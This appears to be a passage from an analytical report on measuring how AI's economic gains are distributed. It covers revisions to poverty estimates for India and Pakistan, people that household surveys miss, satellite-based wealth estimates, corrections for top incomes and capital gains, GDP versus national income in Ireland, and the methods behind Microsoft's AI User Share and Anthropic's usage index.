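Their predictions also depend on the assumption that a household with given characteristics consumes as much in 2022–23 as a similar household did in 2011–12. They tested this on the period from 2004–05 to 2011–12, when the surveys were comparable and poverty fell fast. The predictions came close to the actual fall, which is good evidence for the method but does not prove that the assumption held in the following decade. The assumption would be particularly bad for studying AI, because if AI enabled shopkeepers with the same schooling, homes and families to earn more than before, a model fitted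 to older data would miss the gain unless another characteristic in the model had also changed.

Bhalla and Bhasin (2025), by contrast, find in *Poverty in India over the last decade* that applying consumption growth from the national accounts would have worked much better than the more elaborate methods researchers used while there was no survey. That supports the Bank's general approach to extrapolation. But the finding depends on the accuracy of the new survey. If the longer questionnaire exaggerated the rise in consumption, it would also have made a method that predicted a large rise look more accurate than it was. Some economists also doubt India's growth figures, which Himanshu and colleagues give as one reason for caution.

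The Bank's treatment of inequality is easier to criticise. It left durable goods, hospital stays, rents and some other items out of consumption in both years. Datt points out that these make up only about 3.5 per cent of spending, but a larger share for the rich than for the poor. Leaving them out hardly affects the poverty rate, but it makes India look more equal. The resulting Gini coefficient is about 0.25, which is very low. If wealthy households spent their gains from AI on cars and better hospital care, these figures would miss much of the increase in inequality.

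Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that poverty in India has fallen, but they disagree about how much. An official poverty rate could help settle the question, but the Indian government has not published one for any year since 2011–12. Datt recommends running a bridge survey now, which would still be worthwhile. Without one, any long-run comparison that starts before 2022 will mix changes in people's lives with changes in the questionnaire.

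### How new surveys changed the 2024 estimate

India's next survey, for 2023–24, was very similar to the one before it, so the two are easier to compare. The World Bank applied the same method to both. Its October 2026 brief on India, quoted in Mahapatra's *Poverty in a numerical soup*, gives an extreme poverty rate of 2.6 per cent, half the rate of a year earlier.

The Bank had added this survey to its global figures in September 2026. It replaced an extrapolation and was the main reason the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2024 fell from 846.8 million to 824.3 million. The drop of 22.5 million corrected an overestimate for 2024 and did not mean that people had escaped poverty between March and September 2026.

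Extrapolations for India are prone to errors of this size because so many people live close to the line. According to the same brief, 16.1 per cent of Indians lived on less than $4.20 a day in 2023, so nearly 200 million people were between $3.00 and $4.20. That averages about 16 million people for every ten cents, though probably fewer near $3.00. Underestimating consumption even slightly can therefore add millions of people to the count.

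Six months earlier, in March 2026, the World Bank had added data from a new survey in Pakistan, which moved the estimate in the opposite direction. The estimated 2024 poverty rate in the region covering the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan rose from 11.8 to 14.4 per cent, which added 21 million people to the count of the region's poor. Other revisions partly offset the increase, and the global count rose by about 8 million.

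| Edition | Extreme poverty rate for 2024 | Notable changes to the data |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10.0% | Nowcast |
| September 2025 | 10.3% | New survey from Nigeria, new method for countries without surveys |
| March 2026 | 10.4% | New survey from Pakistan |
| September 2026 | 10.1% | New survey from India |

All four figures are for the same year. The Bank expects the global rate to fall by 0.3 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, which is no more than the latest revision to the 2024 rate.

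New surveys also change the estimates for earlier years. For a year between two surveys, the Bank combines estimates from both, giving more weight to the closer one. A survey in 2027 could therefore change a country's estimates for 2024, 2025 and 2026. If a company had cited falling poverty in those years, the revised estimates might no longer show a fall.

The errors for India and Pakistan went in opposite directions, so nowcasts do not always make the poor look better off than they are. Such errors partly cancel out in a global total but remain in each country's figures, where they would be a serious problem for a claim about how AI's benefits are shared between the two countries.

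### People outside the surveys

Even a recent survey leaves people out. Interviewers usually choose from a list of dwellings based on the last census, so they don't visit people who sleep on the street or live in prisons, barracks and dormitories. Nomads are hard to find, and the list may not include slum homes built since the census. Surveys also miss many of the rich, but that affects measures of inequality more than measures of poverty. Roy Carr-Hill estimated in 2013 that such surveys left out about 250 million people in developing countries, many of them among the poorest.

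Displaced people are another large group, numbering about 123 million at the end of 2024 by the United Nations refugee agency's count. Some live with relatives or rent homes, where an interviewer may reach them. Others live in camps, which many national surveys exclude.

The World Bank multiplies the poverty rate among those surveyed by the country's whole population, which assumes that the people the survey missed are equally likely to be poor. Suppose a country has 20 million people, including 2 million in camps that interviewers never visit. If 40 per cent of those outside the camps are poor, the published count is 8 million. If 80 per cent of those in the camps are poor, the real number is 8.8 million. If AI made only people outside the camps better off, the estimate would imply that people in the camps had benefited too.

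War can stop surveys and also damage the economic statistics that the World Bank uses in their place. Until 2024, the Bank's newest survey for Syria was from 2003. It then added several more, including one from 2022. To fill the gap after 2009, Castaneda Aguilar and colleagues could not use the usual GDP figures because the price index behind them had become unreliable. They adjusted Syria's GDP for consumer prices instead, partly because the result better matched the brightness of the country's lights at night.

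Some countries have no usable survey. The World Bank used to assign them the average poverty rate of their region, but they tend to be poorer than their neighbours. In its September 2025 update, the Bank began predicting poverty in 47 of these economies instead (World Bank, 2025). This is an improvement, but the predictions can't show how AI has affected people there. In March 2026, the Bank corrected its 2026 figures for countries without surveys, which changed the global total.

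### The end of American funding for health surveys

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) are among the most important sources of data on poor countries. Since 1984, the programme has helped governments run more than 400 surveys in about 90 countries, with most of the money coming from the United States Agency for International Development. Interviewers ask about births, child deaths, nutrition, schooling, and possessions such as radios and bicycles.

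In early 2025, the US government stopped the funding as part of its wider cuts to foreign aid. This interrupted surveys already under way and temporarily cut off researchers' access to data from past ones. The Gates Foundation later provided interim money to help finish the work in progress. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, runs a similar programme, the Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, which covers many of the same topics. Neither fully replaces decades of steady American funding.

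The cut has little direct effect on the World Bank's poverty count because the DHS do not record how much households consume. It does affect measures of hardship other than income. If AI helped nurses diagnose sick children, for example, the DHS would be one of the few ways to see whether fewer children died, and whether the improvement reached poor families as well as rich ones. A country that misses a survey now also loses its baseline, since nobody can measure in 2030 how families lived in 2025.

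### Estimating poverty from satellite images

Researchers increasingly use machine learning to estimate living standards where there are no surveys. They train a model on places with both survey data and satellite images to identify which visible features, such as metal roofs, paved roads and lights at night, are associated with wealth. They can then apply the model to images of places without surveys.

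The results are good for comparing places. In 2020, Christopher Yeh, Anthony Perez and colleagues trained models on data from about 20,000 African villages, measuring wealth by the household possessions recorded in the DHS. The models explained about 70 per cent of the variation in wealth between villages in countries left out of their training data. That same year, Togo's government used predictions from satellite images and phone records to direct emergency pandemic cash payments to poorer people, when a new survey would have taken too long.

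Ranking places by wealth is easier than measuring how poor they are. A model with incomplete information is most accurate on average when its estimates are closer to the mean, so it tends to overestimate the wealth of the poorest places and underestimate that of the richest. If it explains 70 per cent of the variation, its estimates will on average show only 70 per cent of a place's distance from the mean. Suppose villages average $4.00 per person per day. The model would typically put a village on $2.00 at $2.60 and one on $6.00 at $5.40. The two villages stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from $4.00 to $2.80.

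Changes in wealth over time are even harder to estimate. Yeh and colleagues could explain at most half of the variation in how district wealth changed. At that level of accuracy, a district whose wealth rose 20 percentage points more than average would typically appear to have gained only 10 points more. Uneven gains from AI would therefore look more evenly shared than they were. Researchers can partly correct for this by scaling up the estimated differences, but they need new survey data to know by how much, and scaling also magnifies the errors for individual places.

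Satellite images would also miss many of AI's benefits. A family that saved money on medicine or had a child who did better at school might not replace its roof for years. New data centres and the roads and power lines that serve them would show up at once, even if nobody living nearby was better off. Satellite estimates are useful for deciding where to send interviewers or aid, but are poor evidence of who has gained from AI. They also depend on the surveys they are supposed to replace, including the DHS.

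### Asking households about AI

No low-income country appears to have a national consumption survey that includes a question about AI use. Some opinion polls in developing countries do include one, but they don't record household consumption in enough detail to calculate living standards. AI use and living standards are therefore recorded in separate data sets, so researchers cannot check whether the people who use AI in a poor country are among its poorer residents.

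Adding a question about AI use would cost little, since many surveys already ask whether anyone in the household has a mobile phone or has used the internet. The wording would need some care, because a farmer who calls an advice line may not know that an AI system is answering, and someone who has never heard of AI may use it every day to translate messages. It would help to ask about specific activities, such as getting advice from an automated service, and whether anyone had paid for them.

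Statisticians would also repeat India's mistake if they added questions about AI while redesigning the rest of the questionnaire, because nobody could tell whether a rise in recorded consumption was real. They could put the new questions at the end of the interview, so that they don't affect the answers about food and other spending. The first answers would be most valuable if collected while few people in poor countries use AI, because they would show how well off users already were before they started using it.

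## Profits, share prices and the top of the distribution

Household surveys are especially weak at recording the incomes of the rich, who own most of the world's companies. If AI raises profits more than wages, much of the gain will go to people whom interviewers rarely reach, in forms that surveys don't cover.

### How a profit drops out of the statistics

Suppose an AI company earns an extra $100 of profit for one of its shareholders. It pays her $20 as a dividend and keeps $80 to build data centres. Investors expect more such profits, so her shares rise in value by $300. She spends $5 of the dividend and saves the rest. Leaving taxes aside, her recorded gain depends on which statistic is used.

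| Statistic | Recorded gain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption survey | $5 | Everything she saves |
| Income survey | $20 | Profit that the company keeps, and the rise in her shares |
| GDP and national income | $100 | The rise in her shares, and the fact that she is the one who gained |
| Income including capital gains | $320 | Nothing, but the $300 could vanish if share prices fall |

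A consumption survey, the usual kind in poorer countries, would record the smallest of these amounts. A tax return would show $20, plus the capital gain if she sold her shares.

The survey figures also depend on her taking part and answering accurately. According to Lustig and Vigorito (2025), surveys miss the rich mainly because rich people refuse more often and under-report their income, and because some statistical offices cap very high answers before releasing the data. In Uruguay, where researchers could link survey answers to outside records, under-reporting rose with income, according to a presentation by Lustig. Surveys can also miss the rich by chance. If one household in 100,000 owns a large stake in a technology company, a survey of 10,000 households has only about a one in ten chance of including such a household.

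### Correcting for the missing rich

One way to estimate the missing income is to compare surveys with national accounts. The World Bank's *Inside the PIP Innovation Hub* does this for more than 2,000 surveys since 1990. Average living standards in the surveys were 26 per cent below household consumption in the national accounts. In Ecuador in 2023, for example, the survey recorded $18 per person per day and the national accounts $24.

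Part of the gap exists because national accounts include items, such as financial services, that surveys often exclude. The Bank's economists therefore assign only half of the gap to the rich. In Ecuador, half the gap is $3 per person per day, which would be $30 for each member of the richest tenth if they received all of it. This correction raises the average Gini coefficient from 36 to 48 (on a 100-point scale) in countries with consumption surveys and from 37 to 44 in those with income surveys. Both averages thus rise above 40, the level above which the Bank considers inequality high.

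The economists admit that the choice of one half is arbitrary. Assigning a quarter of the gap to the rich raises the average Gini by 13 per cent, and assigning all of it raises the Gini by 38 per cent.

In *Correcting for the Missing Rich*, Güzelsoy and Tekgüç (2025) instead divide the whole gap among households in proportion to wealth. They conclude that most official Ginis in developing countries are more than 10 points too low. For Turkey in 2019, their method gave results close to those of two other studies, one of which deliberately surveyed more households in expensive neighbourhoods. But they had to use an average of the wealth distributions in the United States, China and France, which would not change if AI made a few Turkish families much richer.

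Corrections to survey estimates of inequality tend to be smaller in richer countries. *What do household surveys suggest about the top 1% incomes and inequality*, an OECD working paper, raises the average Gini of member countries in 2011 from 31 to 37. *Top Income Adjustments and Inequality* (2021) finds an average increase of only 2.4 points in 26 European countries. Surveys therefore probably understate inequality most in poorer countries, so uncorrected comparisons can make those countries look more equal than they are.

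### The dispute over American top incomes

Tax records cover the rich better than surveys do, but economists disagree about how much top incomes have risen even in the United States, which has decades of these records. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find a much steeper rise than Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who did their research while working for the US Treasury and a congressional tax committee. Both teams start from tax returns and add the income missing from them until the total equals national income.

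| Share of income going to the richest 1% | Piketty, Saez and Zucman | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax, 1979 | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Before tax, 2019 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| Rise before tax, 1979–2019 | 8.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Rise after tax, 1979–2019 | 6.6 points | 1.4 points |

The 5.2-point gap for 2019 was worth about $970 billion. Both teams agree that the income reported on tax returns has become far more concentrated. But tax returns cover only about 60 per cent of national income, and the teams disagree about who receives the rest. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) trace three quarters of the difference to eight assumptions, three of which are especially relevant to AI.

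**Untaxed business profits.** American partnerships, which include many property and oil companies, can deduct the cost of buildings and machines faster than these wear out. In 2019, this kept $411 billion of profit off tax returns, or 2.2 per cent of national income, compared with almost nothing in 1980. Piketty and colleagues allocate 65 per cent of it to the richest 1 per cent, because those people report most partnership profits and losses. Auten and Splinter allocate only 11 per cent to them, because they rely mainly on deductions claimed by sole proprietors, such as ride-share drivers. The effect on the top share in 2019 is:

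(65% − 11%) × 2.2% = 1.2 percentage points

This disagreement and a similar one about another type of private company account for 41 per cent of the difference between the two pretax trends.

Auten and Splinter divide most of the profits that companies keep among shareholders in proportion to the dividends each shareholder reports. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, paid no dividends in 2019, so this method assigns their largest owners almost none of the companies' profits. The same problem would arise with an AI company that reinvested all its profits. Piketty and colleagues instead use estimates of who owns the shares, including *Forbes* magazine's list of the 400 richest Americans. This difference in method and a disagreement about pension funds together account for another 16 per cent of the difference in the pretax trends.

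In their after-tax figures, Auten and Splinter divide half of public spending on things like defence, roads and schools equally among all Americans, which adds $4,500 to each person's income in 2019. Piketty and colleagues divide it in proportion to income, so the spending doesn't affect their measure of inequality. This choice accounts for 15 per cent of the difference between the after-tax trends. If AI made public services better or cheaper, the two methods would again give different results for who had gained.

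Auten and Splinter (2024), in a paper also called *Income Inequality in the United States*, argue that tax returns exaggerate the rise. A 1986 reform encouraged business owners to report on their own returns profits that had stayed inside companies. Marriage rates also fell more among people on low and middle incomes, which increased the number of tax returns and so put more high-income returns in the top 1 per cent. Auten and Splinter also cite tax audits, which show that businesses reporting losses hide a good deal of income. The Tax Policy Center's *Measuring Income Inequality* objects that auditors miss the most sophisticated evasion, which is concentrated among the rich.

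Piketty and colleagues have the better argument about partnerships. They calculate from official data that sole proprietors had no excess deductions in 2019, so it is hard to justify attributing most of the hidden profit to sole proprietors. They acknowledge that economists can reasonably disagree about profits that companies keep. The Congressional Budget Office, using another method, estimated that the top share before tax rose from 9 to 16 per cent, which is between the two teams' results.

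Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, show that recent estimates of the top 1 per cent's share of income range from under 9 to almost 25 per cent, depending partly on whether income includes government benefits and capital gains. They do not endorse any one estimate. AI's effect over a few years would have to be very large to exceed the gap between these estimates. Anyone tracking that effect should therefore follow one series over time rather than compare an early year from one series with a late year from another.

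### Capital gains

Neither team's main series includes capital gains beyond the profits that companies keep. In *The Distribution of Capital Gains in the United States*, Campbell, Robbins and Wylde (2024) estimate that Americans made $116 trillion in capital gains between 1954 and 2021, less than 20 per cent of which appeared on tax returns. Many owners never sell, and some gains, such as those inside pension funds, are exempt from tax.

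Campbell and colleagues used tax data from 2002 to 2021 to estimate what each person owned, then applied the rise in value of each type of asset to estimate who received the capital gains. The richest 1 per cent received 45 per cent of them. Including these gains raised that group's share of income from 18 to 21 per cent. According to Equitable Growth's *Accounting for capital gains in income significantly increases U.S. inequality*, the income share of the richest 10 per cent rose by 5 percentage points over the period when capital gains were included, compared with 1.1 points when they were not.

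Some economists object to counting such gains as income. Suppose a man owns a bond that pays $100 a year forever. If interest rates fall from 5 to 4 per cent, the bond's price rises from $2,000 to $2,500, but he still receives $100 a year. Unless he sells, he is no better off. Splinter makes a different argument, that an asset generates income only when it contributes to the current year's production (quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Splinter*).

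The interest-rate objection is weaker for AI. If a chipmaker's shares rise because investors expect larger profits, and the profits arrive, its owners really are richer. But if the profits don't arrive, a measure that counted the gain in 2025 would have to count a loss later. Stocks made up a record 33 per cent of US household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), compared with about 27 per cent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. The safest approach is to report capital gains separately from income, over several years.

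### Where profits are booked and who receives them

GDP counts output in the country where companies record it. Gross national income (GNI) starts from GDP, adds what residents earn abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn in the country. The two are close for most countries, but multinational companies can create a large gap between them.

Suppose an American AI company sells €100 of subscriptions to firms in Kenya through an Irish subsidiary that owns the rights to the software. The subsidiary pays its Irish staff €10, which leaves €90 of profit if we ignore taxes and the cost of running the model.

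| Country | Effect on GDP | Effect on national income |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | +€100 | +€10 |
| United States | None | +€90 |
| Kenya | Rises only if the software adds more than €100 to output | Same as GDP |

By GDP, Ireland gains the most and the United States gains nothing, although the American company receives nearly all the money.

This happens on a large scale in Ireland. In *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*, the country's Central Statistics Office publishes a modified version of GNI because even ordinary GNI includes a lot of income that doesn't benefit residents.

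| Measure | 2025 | Increase since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | €602 billion | €40.5 billion |
| GNI | €430 billion | €1.6 billion |
| Modified GNI | €334 billion | €12.3 billion |

Irish GDP grew by €40.5 billion, but gross national income (GNI) grew by only €1.6 billion, because profits flowing abroad rose by almost as much as output. To calculate modified GNI, the CSO subtracts another €96 billion from GNI. Most of this is depreciation on patents and other intellectual property, which counts towards Ireland's gross income even where foreign owners bear the cost. The CSO also subtracts depreciation on leased aircraft and the income of mainly foreign-owned companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland.

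After inflation, Ireland's GDP grew by 8.0 per cent in 2025, modified GNI by 4.7 per cent and household spending by 2.6 per cent, according to the CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025*. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from AI. But using GDP to compare countries' gains from AI would greatly overstate Ireland's and understate those of the countries where the companies' owners live. Extrapolating poverty estimates from GDP growth would introduce the same error, because it would count some of the profits sent abroad as reaching local households.

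National income doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can show which country a company belongs to without showing where its shareholders live. When an American company keeps the profits of its Irish subsidiary, statisticians count them as American income. If a Norwegian pension fund owns 1 per cent of the American company, the fund's share of those profits enters Norway's national income only when the company pays a dividend.

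### Who owns AI-related wealth

No official statistics separate AI-related wealth from other wealth. Such wealth would be hard to define, since Microsoft sells both AI and spreadsheets, and an electricity company may owe part of its value to data centres. The best available figures cover wealth in general or all company shares.

According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of the world's people own three quarters of all wealth, and the poorest half own 2 per cent. The richest 0.001 per cent, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorest half. Their share of all wealth rose from almost 4 per cent in 1995 to more than 6 per cent, but most of that period came before the AI boom.

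The total wealth of people in mainland China with $50 million to $100 million has also grown quickly, by nearly 31 per cent a year since 2000, according to a study by the bank UBS reported in Fortune (2026). Much of this growth must come from people joining the group, so it doesn't show how fast a typical member's fortune grew.

The US Federal Reserve publishes the most detailed data, which are quarterly estimates of the shares and investment funds held by each wealth group. The following figures combine its series *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026) and *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th* (2026). The last column assumes 134 million households.

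| US households by wealth | First quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | Rise | Average rise per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | $11.3 trillion | $13.3 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $15 million |
| Rest of the richest 1% | $12.0 trillion | $15.0 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $2.5 million |
| Next 9% | $17.5 trillion | $20.9 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $280,000 |

The richest 1 per cent held about $55 trillion in the third quarter, 31.7 per cent of all US wealth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). If a third of household wealth was in shares, as Axios reports for the end of the year, the richest 1 per cent owned roughly half of those shares.

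These increases do not measure AI's effect, because they include all companies and start from a quarter when share prices had dipped. The holdings of the richest 1 per cent rose by $5.0 trillion in the six months to the third quarter of 2025, but by only $4.4 trillion over the full year to that quarter. CBS News attributes a large part of the market's gains in 2025 to AI investment, but nobody knows how far prices would have risen without it.

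The figures also leave out some owners. The Federal Reserve separately counts the shares workers hold through company pension plans, which spread ownership more widely. The OpenAI foundation's stake in the company belongs to no household. Foreigners own many American shares, but official records often list a fund in Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands instead of the investor behind it. Piketty and colleagues recommend a register that would link every US business to its ultimate owners. Until one exists, nobody can calculate how much of a given AI company belongs to each country or wealth group.

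### Whether most of the value goes to users

Profits and share prices may reflect only a small part of AI's value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied new products and prices fell, so most of the benefit passed to customers. If the same is true of AI, statistics about shareholders would cover only about 2 per cent of the gain.

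Something similar could happen with AI, because AI companies compete with one another and many people use chatbots without paying. But Nordhaus's figure is an average across the whole economy over half a century, and companies can keep much more of the gains where rivals find it hard to enter. Few firms can make the most advanced chips or pay for the largest data centres.

Share prices offer a rough test of whether AI companies will keep as little as 2.2 per cent of the value AI creates. Suppose $5 trillion of the recent rise in the value of shares reflects profits that investors expect from AI. If those profits were 2.2 per cent of AI's total value, the total would be about $227 trillion, or roughly two years of the world's output. AI could conceivably create that much value over several decades. If the total is much smaller, either investors expect AI companies to keep far more than 2.2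 per cent, or they have paid too much for the shares.

The users in Nordhaus's estimate also include businesses. A bank that replaces its call centre with an AI system is one of these users, and its shareholders keep the savings until competition forces it to lower its charges. The former call-centre workers may lose more than they gain as customers, and the estimate doesn't subtract their losses.

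A small share of the value AI creates can be a lot of money per person if few people receive it. If AI created $1 trillion of value a year and 60,000 shareholders received 2 per cent of it, they would get about $333,000 each. The other 98 per cent would come to about $120 for each person in the world. That average would be a poor measure of how widely people shared the gain, because someone who never uses AI, directly or through a business, might receive none of it.

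## Counting AI users country by country

Household surveys in poor countries rarely ask about AI, so most figures on who uses it come from the companies that sell it. Microsoft publishes one of the broadest counts, the AI User Share, an estimate of the share of each country's people aged 15 to 64 who use AI tools. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company calculates it for 147 economies. In the first half of 2025, the estimates ranged from under 5 per cent in Cambodia to 59 per cent in the United Arab Emirates.

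### From Windows computers to whole countries

Microsoft receives telemetry from Windows computers unless their owners opt out. The records show who visits any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, but they cover almost nothing that people do on phones. To get from Windows users to a whole population, Misra and colleagues multiply three numbers:

AI User Share = (share of Windows users who use AI) × (device factor) × (mobile factor)

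For the first number, they count only people with at least 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, because people who rarely use their computer would lower the share. Suppose a country has 600 regular Windows users, 25 per cent of whom use AI, and 400 occasional ones, 5 per cent of whom do. The share using AI is 17 per cent among all 1,000 but 25 per cent with the filter. The filter raises the estimate most where many people use a computer only occasionally.

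In some countries, particularly in Europe, most Windows users opt out of sending data. Where the rate of sharing is below average, Misra and colleagues blend the country's figure with the global average, which gets more weight the lower the rate is. If the global average is 20 per cent and a country has half the average rate of sharing, a recorded 40 per cent becomes 30, and a recorded 10 per cent becomes 15. This makes unreliable figures less erratic, but it also makes countries look more alike than they are.

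The device factor allows for people without a computer. It starts from the number of computers and tablets per working-age person, d, and rescales it:

Device factor = 0.9 × (d − lowest d) / (90th percentile of d − lowest d) + 0.1

The country with the fewest computers therefore gets a factor of 0.1, even if it has only one computer for every hundred people. Misra and colleagues added this floor because estimates for such countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. Their concern is reasonable, since people share computers, but they give no evidence for choosing 0.1 over 0.05 or 0.2.

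To add phone users, they assume that AI use splits between phones and computers as overall web traffic does. They then subtract people who use AI on both, treating the two kinds of use as statistically independent.

Here is the whole calculation for two invented countries where 20 per cent of Windows users use AI. It assumes that the lowest number of computers per person in any country is 0.01 and the 90th percentile is 0.80.

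| Step | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Computers per working-age person | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Device factor | 0.146 | 1 |
| AI users on computers | 2.9% | 20% |
| Phone traffic as a multiple of computer traffic | 3 | 1 |
| AI users on phones | 8.7% | 20% |
| AI User Share, after subtracting overlap | 11.4% | 36.0% |
| Result without rescaling the number of computers | 4.0% | 29.4% |

The rescaling nearly triples the poor country's figure. People in the rich country are about three times as likely to use AI as people in the poor one according to the published measure, but more than seven times as likely without the rescaling. About three quarters of the poor country's estimated users are on phones, where Microsoft has not observed them.

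If a country's ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times its regional average, Misra and colleagues use the regional average instead. This lowers the estimate for countries where nearly everyone goes online by phone. They also acknowledge that people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone, so their method underestimates how many people use both and counts some of them twice. They expect this to cause only a slight overestimate, but if everyone in the rich country who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the true figure there would be 20 per cent instead of 36.

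### Countries with borrowed figures

Microsoft has too little data for 36 of the 147 economies, so it groups them with similar neighbours and gives each the group's average. In sub-Saharan Africa, 29 of the 41 countries in the table have figures imputed this way, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the region's three most populous. Afghanistan and Turkmenistan both have a figure of 5.15 per cent, although Turkmenistan's GDP per person is about 20 times Afghanistan's.

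A group average can be adequate for a regional total but produces strange results for individual countries. Misra and colleagues also express each country's AI User Share as a percentage of the people with internet access, using internet figures that are specific to each country even when the AI figures are not.

| Country | Source of the AI figure | AI User Share | Share of internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
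| Uganda | East African average | 6.37% | 66.09% |
| Burundi | East African average | 6.37% | 55.04% |
| Tanzania | East African average | 6.37% | 22.62% |
| Kenya | Own data | 7.83% | 21.65% |
| Rwanda | Own data | 6.05% | 17.15% |
| Singapore | Own data | 58.63% | 61.41% |

The table's high rates of AI use among internet users in Uganda and Burundi mostly reflect how few people are online, about 10 per cent of people in Uganda and 12 per cent in Burundi. The table gives Uganda a higher rate than Singapore, and Burundi a rate of more than half. If Uganda had half as many internet users, the same calculation would give a rate of more than 130 per cent.

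Imputed figures can also mislead anyone looking for causes. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* names Malawi as a country where AI's weakness in local languages holds back use. That may well be true, but Malawi's figure of 8.91 per cent is an average it shares with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, so it can't show what is different about Malawi.

Misra and colleagues base their main conclusion about poor countries only on countries that have their own data. They compare the 15 countries with the lowest internet access to the other 96.

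| Average AI use | 15 least connected countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age population | 9% | 17% |
| Share of internet users | 23% | 20% |

A company could accurately say either that the least connected countries are far behind in AI use or that their internet users are slightly ahead. Misra and colleagues infer that the main obstacle is a lack of access rather than a lack of demand. They also warn that people who come online later may differ from current users. Where few people have internet access, those who do tend to be richer, better educated and more urban, so the next people to connect would probably use AI less.

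The figures for internet users also mix two populations, because the AI User Share is a percentage of people aged 15 to 64, while internet access is a percentage of the whole population. Suppose a country has 100 people, 55 of them of working age, and 35 internet users, 30 of them of working age. An AI User Share of 12 per cent means 6.6 AI users, or 22 per cent of working-age internet users. Misra and colleagues would instead divide 12 per cent by 35 per cent and get 34 per cent. The mismatch makes little difference in a rich country where nearly everyone is online. It inflates the result most in countries with many children and few internet users, so it could easily account for the least connected countries' three-point lead.

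### The gap between North and South

Microsoft regularly updates its AI adoption averages for the Global North, meaning rich industrial countries, and the Global South, which covers most of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. Its *Global AI adoption in 2025* reported a widening divide, with adoption growing "nearly twice as fast" in the North. The next edition, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), put the North's growth at more than twice the South's. The newest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, come from a report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

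| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio | Growth in North | Growth in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | | |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 4.7% | 5.2% |

Microsoft's comparisons of how fast AI use is growing in the Global North and South are correct only in percentage points. In late 2025, the share of people using AI rose 1.8 points in the North and 1.0 in the South, but because the North started higher, the two shares grew at almost the same relative rate. In the second quarter of 2026, the gap in points widened again even though the South's share grew slightly faster in relative terms. The difference in relative growth that quarter is small enough to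 come from rounding.

The gap in percentage points often widens early in a technology's spread, even if everyone eventually gets the technology. Suppose use in the North goes from 10 to 30, 60, 80 and 88 per cent at two-year intervals, while the South starts at 2 per cent and then follows the same path two years behind. The gap grows from 8 points to 30 and then shrinks back to 8, while the ratio falls throughout, from 5 to 1.1. In Microsoft's figures, the ratio has instead stayed close to 1.8, so neither measure suggests that the South is catching up.

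These averages also support the more flattering claim that more than two thirds of the AI users in Microsoft's estimate live in the South, even though a person there is much less likely to use AI than a person in the North. This is because about four fifths of working-age people must live in the South for the world average to be 18.8 per cent.

Internet access accounts for about half of the difference. In early 2026, 90.1 per cent of people in the North and 65.7 per cent in the South were online. Dividing AI use by internet access gives rates of about 31 per cent for the North and 23 per cent for the South, which lowers the ratio between them from 1.79 to 1.30. So the South as a whole still trails among internet users, unlike the 15 least connected countries in the earlier comparison.

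The two averages hide large differences between countries. In the first half of 2025, the AI User Share was 21 per cent in Vietnam and 17 per cent in Japan, although Japan's GDP per person was about eight times as high. It was 40 per cent in Spain and 27 per cent in Denmark, although Spain's income per person was half Denmark's. The United Arab Emirates has led every edition, and *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that its lead over second-placed Singapore is growing. The United States, where many of the leading models come from, ranked 21st in the second quarter of 2026 with 33.0 per cent, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (IT之家, 2026).

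### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, measures how much people use its own product. Its Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) compares a country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population:

AUI = (country's share of Claude use) / (country's share of working-age people)

An AUI of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use equals its share of working-age people. In the first country figures, from August 2025, the United States accounted for 21.6 per cent of use and about 6 per cent of working-age people in the countries covered, which gave it an AUI of 3.6. India accounted for 7.2 per cent of use but about 27 per cent of working-age people, so its AUI was 0.27.

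Across countries, Anthropic found that 1 per cent more GDP per person went with about 0.7 per cent more use per person. A country ten times as rich would therefore have about five times as much use:

10^0.7 ≈ 5

If that relationship holds, Claude use is less unequal between countries than income is. The relationship is only a correlation, so raising a country's income wouldn't necessarily raise its AI use by that amount. Economists at the International Monetary Fund have nevertheless used Anthropic's data to estimate what AI use is worth.

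Microsoft's AI User Share counts each user once, whereas the AUI counts conversations, so one programmer who talks to Claude all day can count as much in the AUI as dozens of occasional users. Both measures rank Singapore near the top, but they often rank other countries differently.

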